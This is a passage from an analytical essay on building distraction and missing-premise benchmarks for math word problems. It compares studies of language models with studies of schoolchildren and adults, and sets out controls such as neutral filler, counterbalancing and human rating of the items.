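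Mistral-7B did better with the distractor and the examples than it had done on the original problems without a distractor, so the examples must have done more than help it ignore a statement. They supplied the whole solution, and a model could reach 62.5% by copying the working line by line and swapping in the new numbers. Such a model would skip the added statement because the examples have no line for it, without having to judge the statement irrelevant or know what kind of problem it was solving. The results therefore don't show that Mistral-7B acquired the schema and Llama3-8B could not.

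Llama3-8B's failure is just as hard to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the eight examples to make it clear that the extra statement was irrelevant. But the examples could equally have drawn attention to the statement, since it was the only part of the question with no counterpart in them, and a reader might assume that somebody added it for a reason. The Llama and Phi models compared here had also been trained to follow instructions, while the Mistral and Gemma models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The test rewards continuing a pattern, so the base models may have had an advantage. With two models of each type, this is only a guess, but one could easily check it by running both versions of the same model.

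In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) use the idea of a schema to explain errors in problems without added distractors. They argue that models apply a familiar method to problems that only look familiar, as people do when surface details remind them of the wrong type of problem. In one example, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. The task is to find how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. The answer is 200 feet, but a model answered 1,200, the length of her throw with the gemstone.

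Williamson and colleagues took the questions that five small open models got wrong and had a language model reword each one to match the grammar of a similar question that the small model had answered correctly. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points. Mistral-7B, for example, went from 48.3% to 59.7%.

The researchers reworded only the failed questions, so the scores could not go down. Some of the gain might have come from any rewording at all, and the models might have failed some questions they had got right if those had been reworded too. They checked only 10 reworded questions by hand. Part of the improvement may also come from removing irrelevant information, as when models tidied up the untidy questions in GSM-Noise before solving them. In one example, the original question begins by saying that Linus works for a trading company, and the reworded version leaves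 this out.

Neither experiment shows whether models have schemas. A solver with a schema that certain wordings trigger would fail when the wording changed, and so would a solver that has no schema and matches sentences to similar ones. Both would also do better with eight examples of the same question. To tell them apart, a tester needs a task on which copying the pattern of a solution gives the wrong answer.

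### Testing detection apart from solving

Problems with missing information provide such a task, because they leave a gap in the usual solution. AI researchers have begun to use them. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) includes the Missing-Premise Benchmark, a set of 274 problems with missing or conflicting information. The paper accepts responses that ask for what is missing, give an answer that depends on a stated assumption, or decline to answer. None of the models it compared did well on all six types of fault.

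A benchmark made up only of faulty problems would reward a model for objecting to everything. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) demonstrates this by training copies of a model on different mixtures of problems. The copy trained only on complete problems asked for the missing information in just 0.5% of cases where a premise was missing. The copy trained only on incomplete problems asked every time, even when nothing was missing, and solved none of the complete problems. The copy trained on both asked in 78.4% of cases where a premise was missing and in only 4.1% of cases where the problem was complete, and it solved as many complete problems as the copy trained only on those.

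A model can also notice a fault in a problem and still not act on it. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other was physically impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. Models had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that anything might be wrong. Models that were better at solving problems generally rejected more of the impossible ones, with large exceptions. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

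Three newer Claude models failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in 90. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the flaw, and in 11 it then solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". Someone who read only the status would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the flaw. When Yang and Wang retested four models with the option "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

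A distraction benchmark can borrow from both text editing and these newer tests. Each base problem would come in sufficient, irrelevant and missing versions. Kendall Hunt, a schoolbook publisher, has a first-grade lesson that suggests one more. Children sort stories into those with extra information and those without enough, and then discover that a story can have both faults. For the pencil problem, the set could look like this:

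| Version | Change to the base problem | Correct label | Correct solution | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | none | sufficient | 19 | "cannot be solved" |
| Extra number with no slot | add "The shop is 12 km away" | irrelevant | 19 | 31 or 7 |
| Extra number that fits a second change | add "Four of her pencils are shorter than the rest" | irrelevant | 19 | 15 |
| Missing number | "3 boxes of new pencils" instead of "3 boxes of 8 pencils" | missing | cannot be solved | any definite number |
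| Missing and extra number | the same, and add "Her friend Leo has 7 pencils" | missing and irrelevant | cannot be solved | 16 |

A tester would use the set twice, once asking for the label and once for the solution, with a fresh conversation for every item. Labelling a problem "irrelevant" in effect warns the model, so a solution given afterwards would not show what the model does without a warning. For the same reason, the request for a solution should allow "cannot be solved" on every item without hinting that it is the right answer to some of them.

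The label and the answer together are more informative than either alone. If a model labels the short pencils irrelevant but still answers 15, it has detected the distractor and used it anyway, which in a person might be a failure of inhibition. A model that answers 19 but labels the problem sufficient may have skipped the sentence about short pencils without considering whether it was relevant.

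The last version in the table is the most likely to mislead a solver that only looks for numbers to use. The number of pencils in a box is missing, and Leo's 7 is also a number of pencils. Using 7 as the box size gives 3 × 7 − 5 = 16, a plausible number of pencils for Mira to have left.

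## When is "irrelevant" information not irrelevant?

Text editing works only if the solver and the tester agree about which statements matter, and solvers have good reasons to think that all of them do. People usually mention things because they matter, and textbooks seldom print a number that pupils don't need. Someone who subtracts the 4 short pencils may be applying a rule that works almost everywhere outside distraction tests.

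### Why listeners expect relevance

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers follow certain maxims. They give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and express themselves clearly. Listeners assume that speakers do this, which helps them work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener looks for a reason to mention prison, and may conclude that the friend is easily tempted.

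Grice also notes that excess information can mislead because hearers may think there is some particular point in it. A speaker who breaks a maxim openly alerts the listener that something unusual is going on, while one who breaks it quietly is liable to mislead. In a problem about pencils, a solver can see that "It is raining" doesn't matter, but "Four of her pencils are shorter than the rest" looks like part of the problem. The distractors that most resemble the needed information are also the hardest to recognize as irrelevant, so Grice's account and the similarity account predict much the same ranking of which distractors mislead most. A tester could tell the two accounts apart by keeping the sentence the same and changing what the solver believes about its source.

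In *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, 44 German students made judgements using information about how common something was in general, along with personal details that were no help. They relied more on the personal details when they were told a psychologist had written them than when they were told a computer had drawn them at random.

Research on the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information, is less clear. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless gave people favourable or unfavourable facts about a product. Adding irrelevant facts weakened the influence of the useful ones, but not when the researchers cast doubt on whether the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak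 support, if any, for a conversational explanation. The studies in *The dilution effect* used witness testimony to minimise conversational influence, and the effect still appeared. People's expectation that what they are told is relevant probably explains some, but not all, of the influence of irrelevant information.

### The rules of the word problem game

Pupils have another reason to use every number. In *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer list the rules that pupils seem to follow in school. According to these rules, every problem makes sense and has one exact answer, the text contains everything needed to solve it, and pupils solve it by calculating with the numbers given, almost certainly all of them. De Corte and colleagues acknowledge that the list is largely hypothetical, with little direct evidence beyond pupils' remarks in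 interviews.

There is much stronger evidence that pupils treat word problems as cut off from real life, a habit educators call the suspension of sense-making. In 1994, Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure gave 75 Flemish fifth graders ordinary problems mixed with ones that need some thought about the situation. For example, Bruce lives 17 km from school and Alice lives 8 km from the same school. How far apart do they live? Pupils usually answer 25 km, but the distance could be anything from 9 to 25 km, depending on the directions in which Bruce and Alice live. Only 17% of the pupils' reactions to problems like this showed any sign of realistic thinking, and researchers have replicated the finding in several other countries, including Germany, Japan and Venezuela.

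Answering 25 km and subtracting the short pencils are both mistakes that would follow from the belief that the text contains exactly what matters. The first leaves out something relevant that the text doesn't mention, and the second uses something irrelevant that it does.

Warnings do little to change this. Telling pupils that some problems might be unsolvable, and inviting them to mark those problems, had a weak effect at best. A realistic setting helped much more. In one study, pupils had to work out how many 40-seat buses 328 people need, and only 2 of 20 gave a realistic answer (9 buses, not 8.2). When a similar problem was part of a phone call to order minivans for a party, 16 of 20 pupils gave an appropriate answer. The groups were small, but the large difference suggests that the pupils taking the ordinary test could have reasoned about the situation and didn't think the test called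 for it.

They may have been right. De Corte and colleagues describe a study in which 332 student teachers marked pupils' answers to such problems and scored 56% of the unrealistic answers as correct, but only 47% of the realistic ones.

### How old is the captain?

In the captain problem, the most famous case of suspended sense-making, 76 of 97 children calculated a captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats on his ship. The problem has no correct answer, so it doesn't test whether irrelevant numbers distract children from one. The original report, *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), came from IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. The children were in the classes for ages seven to nine. Some English-language accounts call them "first and second graders", which would make them about a year younger.

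The researchers then gave similar absurd problems to 13 classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. In the younger classes, 127 of 171 children took the problems seriously, compared with 23 of 118 in the two years above. Elsewhere, the report puts the share of older children who gave an age at about a third. Some children had doubts but answered anyway. One gave the captain's age as 26 and approved of the problem, but said they couldn't see what sheep had to do with a captain.

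Others were selective. The researchers gave a class of 28 a problem in which 10 of 36 sheep fall off a boat, again asking the captain's age, and then one about a classroom with 7 rows of 4 tables, asking the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they couldn't solve the first but calculated that the teacher was 28. Both calculations give a believable age, 26 and 28, so the pupils weren't just judging whether the answer was plausible. Perhaps the tables seemed relevant because tables and teachers both belong in a classroom.

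An older pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected 130 and 120 as too big and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The pupil checked the answers against the real world but never questioned whether the age could be worked out from the numbers. Another child, told "You have 10 red pencils in your left pocket" and asked for their own age, said 20. When the researchers objected that this was plainly false, the child blamed them for not giving the right numbers.

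Models sometimes respond in similar ways. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* reports tests of five OpenAI models on 39 classic problems, nearly all of this awkward kind. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5 (2025). In one reply to a faulty problem, GPT-4.1 expressed a doubt and then followed the rules, like the child with the captain. It calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

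The instruction that came with every problem, "You're solving a mathematical word problem", may encourage this, since a model could take it to mean that the classroom rules apply. Existing benchmarks may also reward the habit. In a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, a widely used collection of simple arithmetic problems, the reviewers found nine that made no sense and 17 more that were solvable but unrealistic. SVAMP has a numerical answer for every problem, so a model that objected to the nonsensical ones would lose marks.

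### Mindless math

Adults also do calculations that a problem doesn't need. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, asked how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box 3 feet deep, wide and long. Just over half of the participants answered 27, and only 26% answered zero.

In the first of their main studies, 1,794 people each solved one problem, with either easy or harder numbers. In the chips problem, Joey buys a pack of chips, and the text gives the prices of a bottle of water, a pack of chips and a pack of gum. The question is how much he spent in total. In the pens problem, Billy has some pens and gives away some pencils, and the question is how many pens he has left. In the packing problem, a man packs toilet rolls into boxes and the boxes into crates, and the question is how many boxes he needs. These are the results in percent:

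| Problem | Numbers | Correct | Needless calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $3.00, $1.00, $2.00 | 73 | 23 |
| Chips | $1.05, $0.75, $1.70 | 58 | 37 |
| Pens | 4 pens, 2 pencils | 90 | 10 |
| Pens | 28 pens, 9 pencils | 72 | 27 |
| Packing | 10 rolls, 5 per box, 2 boxes per crate | 92 | 7 |
| Packing | 288 rolls, 12 per box, 6 boxes per crate | 72 | 24 |

The prices of the water and the gum are distractors, since Joey bought only the chips. In the experiments on the architect's sketches and similar stories, an irrelevant number lowered adults' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but more than a quarter of adults got the chips problem wrong. Lawson and colleagues didn't test the problem without the extra prices, so they couldn't calculate how much those prices lowered accuracy, but few adults would get the price of a single item wrong.

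The conversational account explains part of this. "In total" is an odd phrase to use about one pack of chips, and a list of three prices suggests that the writer wants a sum. But the wording is the same with easy and harder numbers, and the share of people who added the prices rose from 23% to 37%. An expectation of relevance doesn't obviously explain that rise.

People might add the prices less often when the sum is easy because it seems too simple to be a real question and they suspect a trick. Lawson and colleagues tested this in a second study, in which 602 people chose the three prices from menus. This should have made them less likely to think the experimenter had picked the numbers for a reason. The difference remained, with 53% adding the prices when the menu offered round numbers and 68% when it offered awkward ones. People who reread the problem reported suspecting a trick about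 equally often in both groups. But participants chose only the prices. The researchers still decided to mention water and gum, and participants could have read a purpose into that.

Lawson and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a harder sum distracts people from working out what the question asks, or that doing the harder sum seems more impressive. The effect has limits. In one comparison, the share of correct answers fell from 58% to 46% as the prices became more awkward, then rose to 63% when the sum was harder still. They also say that most problems wouldn't show the effect, and they tested only online participants with little at stake. Still, benchmark designers should expect errors to depend on the calculation a distractor makes possible as well as on its wording.

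### Mathematics as communication

If people write problems for a purpose, it may be useful for a model to pay attention to that purpose. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people make mathematics for other people, so the choice between two equivalent forms carries information. They list sensitivity to logically extraneous information among the behaviors that researchers treat as brittleness but may be helpful.

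In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems from pairs of equations that were the same except for their order, then had to recover each equation from its word problem. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reverse order only 0.2% of the time, so the word problems must have preserved something about how the equation was written. In another experiment, four small models generally assigned higher probability to the usual order of steps in a proof than to logically equivalent orders.

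These results show that models pick up conventions that a purely symbolic solver would miss. They don't show that a model is right to use an extra number, because neither experiment included one. A model can notice that someone chose to mention the short pencils and still give the correct answer, 19.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) measured what people do with text that seems to have no purpose. Participants saw a passage, an instruction and then a second sentence. The underlying task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the passage. Sometimes the researchers replaced the instruction with an irrelevant remark, such as a complaint about inflections (grammatical word endings). At other times they used a misleading instruction that asked for a different task. For example, one passage explained that a male rabbit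 is a buck and a female is a doe, and the second sentence stated that a female is a buck. The instruction asked whether the passage and sentence shared many similar words, so the answer was yes, while the answer to the underlying task was no.

People ignored the irrelevant remarks and did the underlying task well. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and scored lower on that task, but only because they did what the experimenters had asked. Of the four models, T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the underlying task regardless of the instruction. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently.

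In a small pilot, students judged whether each of a series of sentences was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, and some students began to doubt they had understood the question. One decided that grammar might also cover whether a statement was true. Grice would have expected this, since a question with the same answer every time seems to have no point.

The study also corrected an earlier mistake by two of its researchers. They had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions, so they took the models' success with them as a sign that models don't read instructions as people do. Any distraction benchmark without human results relies on a similar assumption about what people would ignore.

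### Re-testing GSM-NoOp

In March 2026, researchers repeated the GSM-NoOp test, in which GPT-4o had lost 32 points to null-effect statements like the one about smaller kiwis. Apple had never released the items, so the researchers made new ones. They took 1,000 questions from the parent benchmark, ten from each of its 100 templates, and had Claude Opus 4.6 add a plausible but irrelevant numerical statement to each. Removing malformed items left 945. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all showed a large drop similar to the original.

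The re-testers then had GPT-5.5 classify the 945 statements as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and it judged only 117 irrelevant. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The re-testers concluded that the large drop had come from models reasonably guessing that the added statements mattered.

Some of the rejections were clearly correct. In one rejected statement, a review finds that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which would change his score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this statement after being told not to change the answer, so irrelevant statements are evidently hard to write. Two other rejected statements give last month's sale price and the weight bags "used to" contain last season. Many readers would ignore both, because the questions are about the present. Yet GPT-5.5 kept a statement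 about days Luis took off in an earlier month, which is irrelevant for the same reason.

Using a model as the auditor creates a more serious problem, because the filter may remove the very items that fool models. Suppose that 100 added statements include 40 that are truly ambiguous and 60 that a careful person would ignore, and that models get 20 of those 60 wrong. An auditor with the same weakness would label those 20 ambiguous too and remove them. Models would then show no loss on the remaining 40, even though they fail a third of the original 60.

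The re-testers partly addressed this by having Claude Opus audit the items too. It was more lenient and kept 36% of them, or about 340. The losses on those items were also indistinguishable from zero, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strict standard. But Claude Opus had also written the statements and was one of the models under test, so it is hardly an independent judge.

The two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement may be about strictness. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting an item, it implies that about 100 of GPT-5.5's 117 items were also among Claude Opus's 340. The auditors would then mostly agree on the clearest cases and disagree about where to draw the line.

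The 117 items are also too few to rule out a modest loss. For a model that gets 95% of them right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 117), or about 4 points either way. A measured loss of 2 points could therefore reflect a true loss of about 6, and the margin is actually wider because many items share a template. But the re-test does show that models lose far less than 30 points on the statements that both kinds of audit would accept.

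If GPT-4o again lost 32 points, it made about 300 extra mistakes, nearly all on the 828 statements that GPT-5.5 rejected. The important question is whether people would find those statements ambiguous. The re-testers argue that nobody would mention unusually small fruit without wanting the solver to exclude it. This goes too far, because it would make almost any distractor ambiguous. A reader may wonder why Oliver's five kiwis are smaller and still be certain they are kiwis. A benchmark item needs a definite answer, but it can include sentences that its writer had no good reason to add.

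Human ratings could show which statements leave the answer definite. People who knew nothing about the models' results would read each of the 945 problems and judge whether the added statement could change the answer. If they agreed that most of the 828 rejected statements couldn't change it, the models' mistakes on those items would count as distraction that the audits had hidden. If the raters were divided, the items would have no single correct answer, and the re-testers would be right about them. The ratings would also show whether either auditor is a good substitute for people.

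Raters' judgments wouldn't show how often people make the same mistakes, because raters are already paying attention to the added statement, while solvers come to it unprepared. To find out how often people make them, other people would have to solve the problems.

### Permission to ignore

A tester can also change what the solver has reason to assume. In GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues did this by adding a two-sentence instruction before the solved example. The first sentence told the model to solve grade school math problems, and the second was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." With both sentences, accuracy on the variants rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the number of base problems for which code-davinci-002 solved every tested variant rose from 6 to 15 out of 100. The first sentence alone made no significant difference.

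According to Grice, speakers can opt out of a maxim by making it plain that they won't follow it, as when someone declines to say more about a subject. Telling a model that a problem may contain irrelevant information cancels the implication that everything in the problem matters. A model that answers correctly only when told this may have been able to judge relevance all along, but nothing in the original prompt indicated that it should.

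Accuracy had fallen by 22.6 points from the base problems, and the instruction recovered only 5.4 of them, about a quarter. The remaining loss could be genuine distraction, or the instruction could be too weak to overcome a strong expectation, as the warnings to schoolchildren were. Besides giving the model permission to ignore information, the instruction hints that some of it is irrelevant. A benchmark should therefore report scores with and without the instruction. The score without it is closer to how a model treats an ordinary user's message, while the score with it is better evidence of whether the model can tell which information matters.

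### Screening the items

Before testing any model, a designer can check each distractor as follows.

1. The writer of the distractor states in one sentence why the answer doesn't change.
2. Someone else makes the best case for the answer a solver would get by using the distractor. "The writer must have mentioned it for a reason" doesn't count, because it applies to every distractor.
3. People who haven't seen the answer key solve the problem. They then see both answers and say which ones a careful reader could defend.
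4. The designer keeps the item if nearly all of them defend only the intended answer, using a threshold set in advance. Otherwise the designer rewrites the item or drops it.
5. The designer makes these decisions without looking at any model's answers, and publishes the rejected items with the rest.

In the third step, whether raters defend an answer matters more than whether they got it right. Someone who answers 15 and then sees that it must be 19 has been distracted, which is what the item is for. Removing every item that people got wrong would discard the best distractors.

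Here is how the first steps apply to the last two sentences from the pencil problem:

| | (d) Four of her pencils are shorter than the rest. | (e) Four of her pencils are broken. |
|---|---|---|
| Why the answer stays 19 | Length doesn't affect how many pencils there are. | A broken pencil is still a pencil. |
| Best case for 15 | None, apart from the fact that the writer mentioned it. | Mira can't write with a broken pencil, so it isn't one she has left in any useful sense. |
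| Expected result | Keep, if the raters agree. | Rewrite or drop. |

The designer can fix the broken-pencil problem by changing the question to "How many pencils, broken or not, does she have left?" The answer is then 19, but the new wording also tells the solver to ignore the 4. The designer can instead make the breakage matter by writing "Four of the pencils she has left then break. How many unbroken pencils does she have?" The answer is now 15, and a model that has learned to skip the last statement before the question will get it wrong.

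## What must be held constant?

Raters can confirm that adding a sentence about Leo's pencils still leaves Mira with 19, but the sentence changes the problem in other ways. It makes the text longer, introduces another number and another character, and moves the fact about Mira's brother further from the question. Any of these changes could cause a wrong answer. To attribute an error to the sentence's irrelevance, a tester needs a control problem that shares all the other changes.

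### What else an added sentence changes

Length is the best-studied of these changes. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested models on true-or-false questions that depend on two facts. For example, if Samantha is younger than Julie and Julie is younger than Julian, is Samantha younger than Julian? The researchers padded the text from about 250 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to about 3,000 without changing the question. The average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%. Every model lost accuracy even when the padding only repeated the two paragraphs that contained the facts, and so added nothing irrelevant.

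The usual control is neutral filler with the same number of tokens as the distractor, put in the same place. But filler can have effects of its own. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. All five models they tested wrote shorter reasoning, and the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In the reasoning the researchers inspected by hand, a Qwen model dismissed the plays in a few words but also double-checked its answers less often. A few hundred tokens of filler were enough to shorten another Qwen model's reasoning by 18%. Testers should therefore report how much the filler lowers accuracy rather than assume it has no effect.

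An extra number also changes how many quantities a problem contains. A solver who multiplies and subtracts at random has more ways to go wrong with four numbers than with three. One control is to replace the extra number with a word, as the Canadian researchers did when they compared "5 fingers" with "some fingers". "Her friend Leo has some pencils" has as many words as "Her friend Leo has 7 pencils" and the same characters and objects. When a benchmark adds several distractors, their number should vary independently of the solution's difficulty. Yang and colleagues did this in GSM-DC, which generates problems from a graph.

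An added sentence can also make the rest of the problem harder to read. If Mira's friend were called Lea, "How many does she have left?" could be about either girl. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model check its own distractors for such faults. The model rejected sentences that made a pronoun ambiguous, started a new story or gave the irrelevance away with a phrase such as "but he doesn't buy any". The checks also required that the distractor not change which people a word like "they" covers. A tester can also control for vocabulary by using equally common words in the filler and the distractor.

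Position matters because models don't treat all parts of a text alike. Levy and colleagues often found the highest accuracy when the needed facts came last, next to the question. A distractor placed just before the question pushes the facts out of that position. Researchers can control for this by putting every added sentence in the same place, then repeating the whole test with the sentences somewhere else. Without the repeat, the results apply to only one position.

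Distance must also be held constant, because a sentence inserted between two needed facts, or between a fact and the question, makes the solver connect information that is further apart. Most of the models Levy and colleagues tested did better when the two facts were adjacent than when padding separated them. Putting filler where the distractor would go keeps the distances equal.

### One design in full

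The pencil problem can show how these controls fit together. All six versions below end with "How many pencils does she have now?" instead of "How many does she have left?", which would sound odd in the version where Mira receives pencils. The added sentence always has six words and comes just before the question. If it includes a number, that number is 7.

| Version | Added sentence | Correct answer |
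|---|---|---|
| Base problem | none | 19 |
| Neutral filler | It is early in the morning. | 19 |
| Filler with a number | It is 7 in the morning. | 19 |
| Dissimilar distractor | The shop is 7 km away. | 19 |
| Similar distractor | Her friend Leo has 7 pencils. | 19 |
| Added relevant step | Leo then gives her 7 pencils. | 26 |

The sentences have equal numbers of words but may differ slightly in tokens, so the tester should count those for each model. The comparisons between versions then isolate the following:

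| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Base problem and neutral filler | reading one more sentence |
| Neutral filler and filler with a number | the presence of a number |
| Filler with a number and dissimilar distractor | a number that measures something in the story |
| Dissimilar and similar distractor | sharing the object, unit and kind of owner with the question |
| Neutral filler and similar distractor | the whole distraction cost, apart from length |
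| Base problem and added relevant step | doing one more calculation |
| Similar distractor and added relevant step | judging whether the 7 belongs in the calculation |

Suppose a model solves 95% of base problems, 90% when neutral filler is added and 80% when a similar distractor is added. A benchmark without the filler condition would show a loss of 15 points. Five of those points come from adding any sentence, so distraction accounts for the other 10.

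The added relevant step also helps identify a model that always skips the sentence before the question, because that model gets only the last version wrong. A model that uses every number gets the last version right but fails the three versions with an irrelevant 7.

The similar and dissimilar distractors still differ in several features. To find out which feature matters, a tester can add sentences that differ in only one, such as "Leo has 7 stamps", and shorten the filler to the same length.

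### Rotating the stories

A real test needs many stories, and some are harder than others. Suppose solvers get 95% right on the pencil story and 75% on a story about train times. If the pencil story appears only without a distractor and the train story only with one, the test will show a 20-point drop even if the distractor does nothing. Counterbalancing prevents this by rotating the materials so that every story appears equally often in every condition.

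Differences between stories can be this large for models too. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated logic puzzles about food, animals, universities and mathematics. The logical structures were the same for all four topics, but DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode solved 96.7% of the puzzles about universities and 77.9% of those about mathematics. It tended to bring outside knowledge about numbers into the mathematics puzzles.

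People remember stories, so nobody should see the pencil problem twice. With six conditions, a tester can split 60 stories into six sets of ten and the participants into six groups. The first group sees set A as base problems, set B with neutral filler, and so on, while the second group sees set B as base problems and set C with filler. Each participant solves all 60 stories once, ten per condition, and every story appears in all six conditions across the groups. The experiments on the architect's sketches were replicated partly because of doubts about whether they had done this, and the replication found no effect.

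Participants also learn from the test. In the six-version design, four of the five kinds of added sentence are irrelevant, so an attentive person would soon start ignoring the last sentence. Extra problems with relevant last sentences can even out the proportions.

Counterbalancing is easier with models than with people. A model that starts every problem in a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the previous one, so the tester can give it all six versions of every story. But a good similar distractor is hard to write for some stories, and raters may reject the one the tester wrote. If the tester drops only that version, the similar-distractor condition will have different stories from the others. The tester should rewrite the distractor or drop the story from every condition.

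### Two benchmarks and their controls

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has unusually good controls. It has 2,880 puzzles, 576 at each level of distraction (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 distractor rules). Every level has the same mix of topics, correct answers and solution sizes. A distractor rule shares at least one property with the useful rules but doesn't affect whether any conclusion follows from them. The researchers shuffled the rules so models couldn't pick out the distractors by position.

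Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the least robust model tested, scored 76.7% on puzzles with no distractors and 50.4% on puzzles with 20 distractor rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 99.7% to 98.8%. To find out whether length caused Qwen's drop, the researchers added 600 tokens of filler, about the length of 20 distractor rules, to the puzzles with no distractors. Qwen scored 75.7%, so length seems to explain only about 1 point of its 26-point drop.

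This is good evidence that the distractor rules caused that model's drop in performance, but the filler was easy to ignore. It was placeholder text labelled "Unimportant Content" at the end of the puzzle, while the distractor rules were mixed in among the useful ones. The filler test also covered only one model. A harder control would put ordinary prose between the rules, separating the useful rules as much as the distractors do.

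The wording may not have been constant either. A language model translated all of a puzzle's rules, including its distractors, from logic into English in a single pass, so the plain and distracted versions of a puzzle could have ended up with different stories. Automatic checks confirmed that the translation preserved the logic, but not that the versions matched in other ways.

An MIT study, *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025), used fewer controls. It added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles after school problems, filling up to 90% of the space that a model can read at once. Ten models lost an average of 55.9 points. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, but OpenAI's o1-preview lost only 3.6.

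Several things besides irrelevance could explain these losses. The documents were extremely long, and some models received far more text than others because models differ in how much they can read. A line introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", which presents the irrelevant text as relevant. Models also gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they repeated themselves until they ran out of space. This is a serious fault, but a different one from using the wrong number.

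In another condition, the added details were related to the story but unnecessary, and the average loss was 7 points. Each model wrote the additions to its own problems, so a model that wrote less distracting additions had an easier test. Each experiment also used a new random set of 56 problems. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its scores on two different sets of 56 can easily differ by 11 points by chance, which is more than the average loss being measured. Using the same problems in every condition would have removed most of this noise without any extra testing.

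### Choosing the base problems

Keeping only base problems that some prompting method has already solved, as GSM-IC did, exaggerates the loss from distraction, even though it sounds reasonable because a solver can't be distracted from a solution it couldn't find anyway.

Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem in a large collection on each run. A tester runs it once and keeps only the problems it solved, so its recorded accuracy on them is 100%. If the tester runs those problems again unchanged, the model will solve only about 80% of them. If the tester had added a distractor before the second run, the 20-point drop would have looked like the distractor's effect.

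Shi and colleagues took the most likely word at each step instead of a random one, so repeating the same prompt would have given nearly the same answer. The luck came from the wording, which would explain why code-davinci-002 did so much better on the chosen problems than on the broader set. On the chosen problems, text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%, about half of code-davinci-002's 22.6-point loss. That could be because the selection favoured code-davinci-002, though the two models also differ in other ways.

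Neutral filler removes most of this problem. Like the distractor, it changes the wording, so a lucky solution can fail with either one. The selection therefore affects the gap between filler and distractor much less than the gap between base problem and distractor. A tester can also choose the problems using a model that is not under test.

Easy problems cause the opposite error. Rodionov and colleagues had a model attempt 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the long irrelevant text, and accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. They had sorted the problems by the model's accuracy without the text, which slightly inflates the starting scores of the easy problems and lowers those of the hard ones. That would make the loss on hard problems look smaller, so it can't explain the result. A benchmark made only of problems that models always solve could miss the effect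 entirely, so the base problems should be ones that models usually but not always solve.

### Training data, prompts and scoring

Unlike a human participant, a model may have seen the base problem during training and could remember the answer to it but not to the variant. Part of the apparent effect of distraction would then be the loss of that help. The renamed and renumbered copies that Mirzadeh and colleagues generated avoid this problem, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new numbers were larger on average than those in the originals. After they adjusted for number size, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for about half of the models that had shown a significant change on the copies.

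The solution is to write new base problems and use the same names and numbers in every version. The distractors also need to be new and varied. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that templates make distractors predictable, so a solver who notices that sentences about humidity never matter can skip them without thinking.

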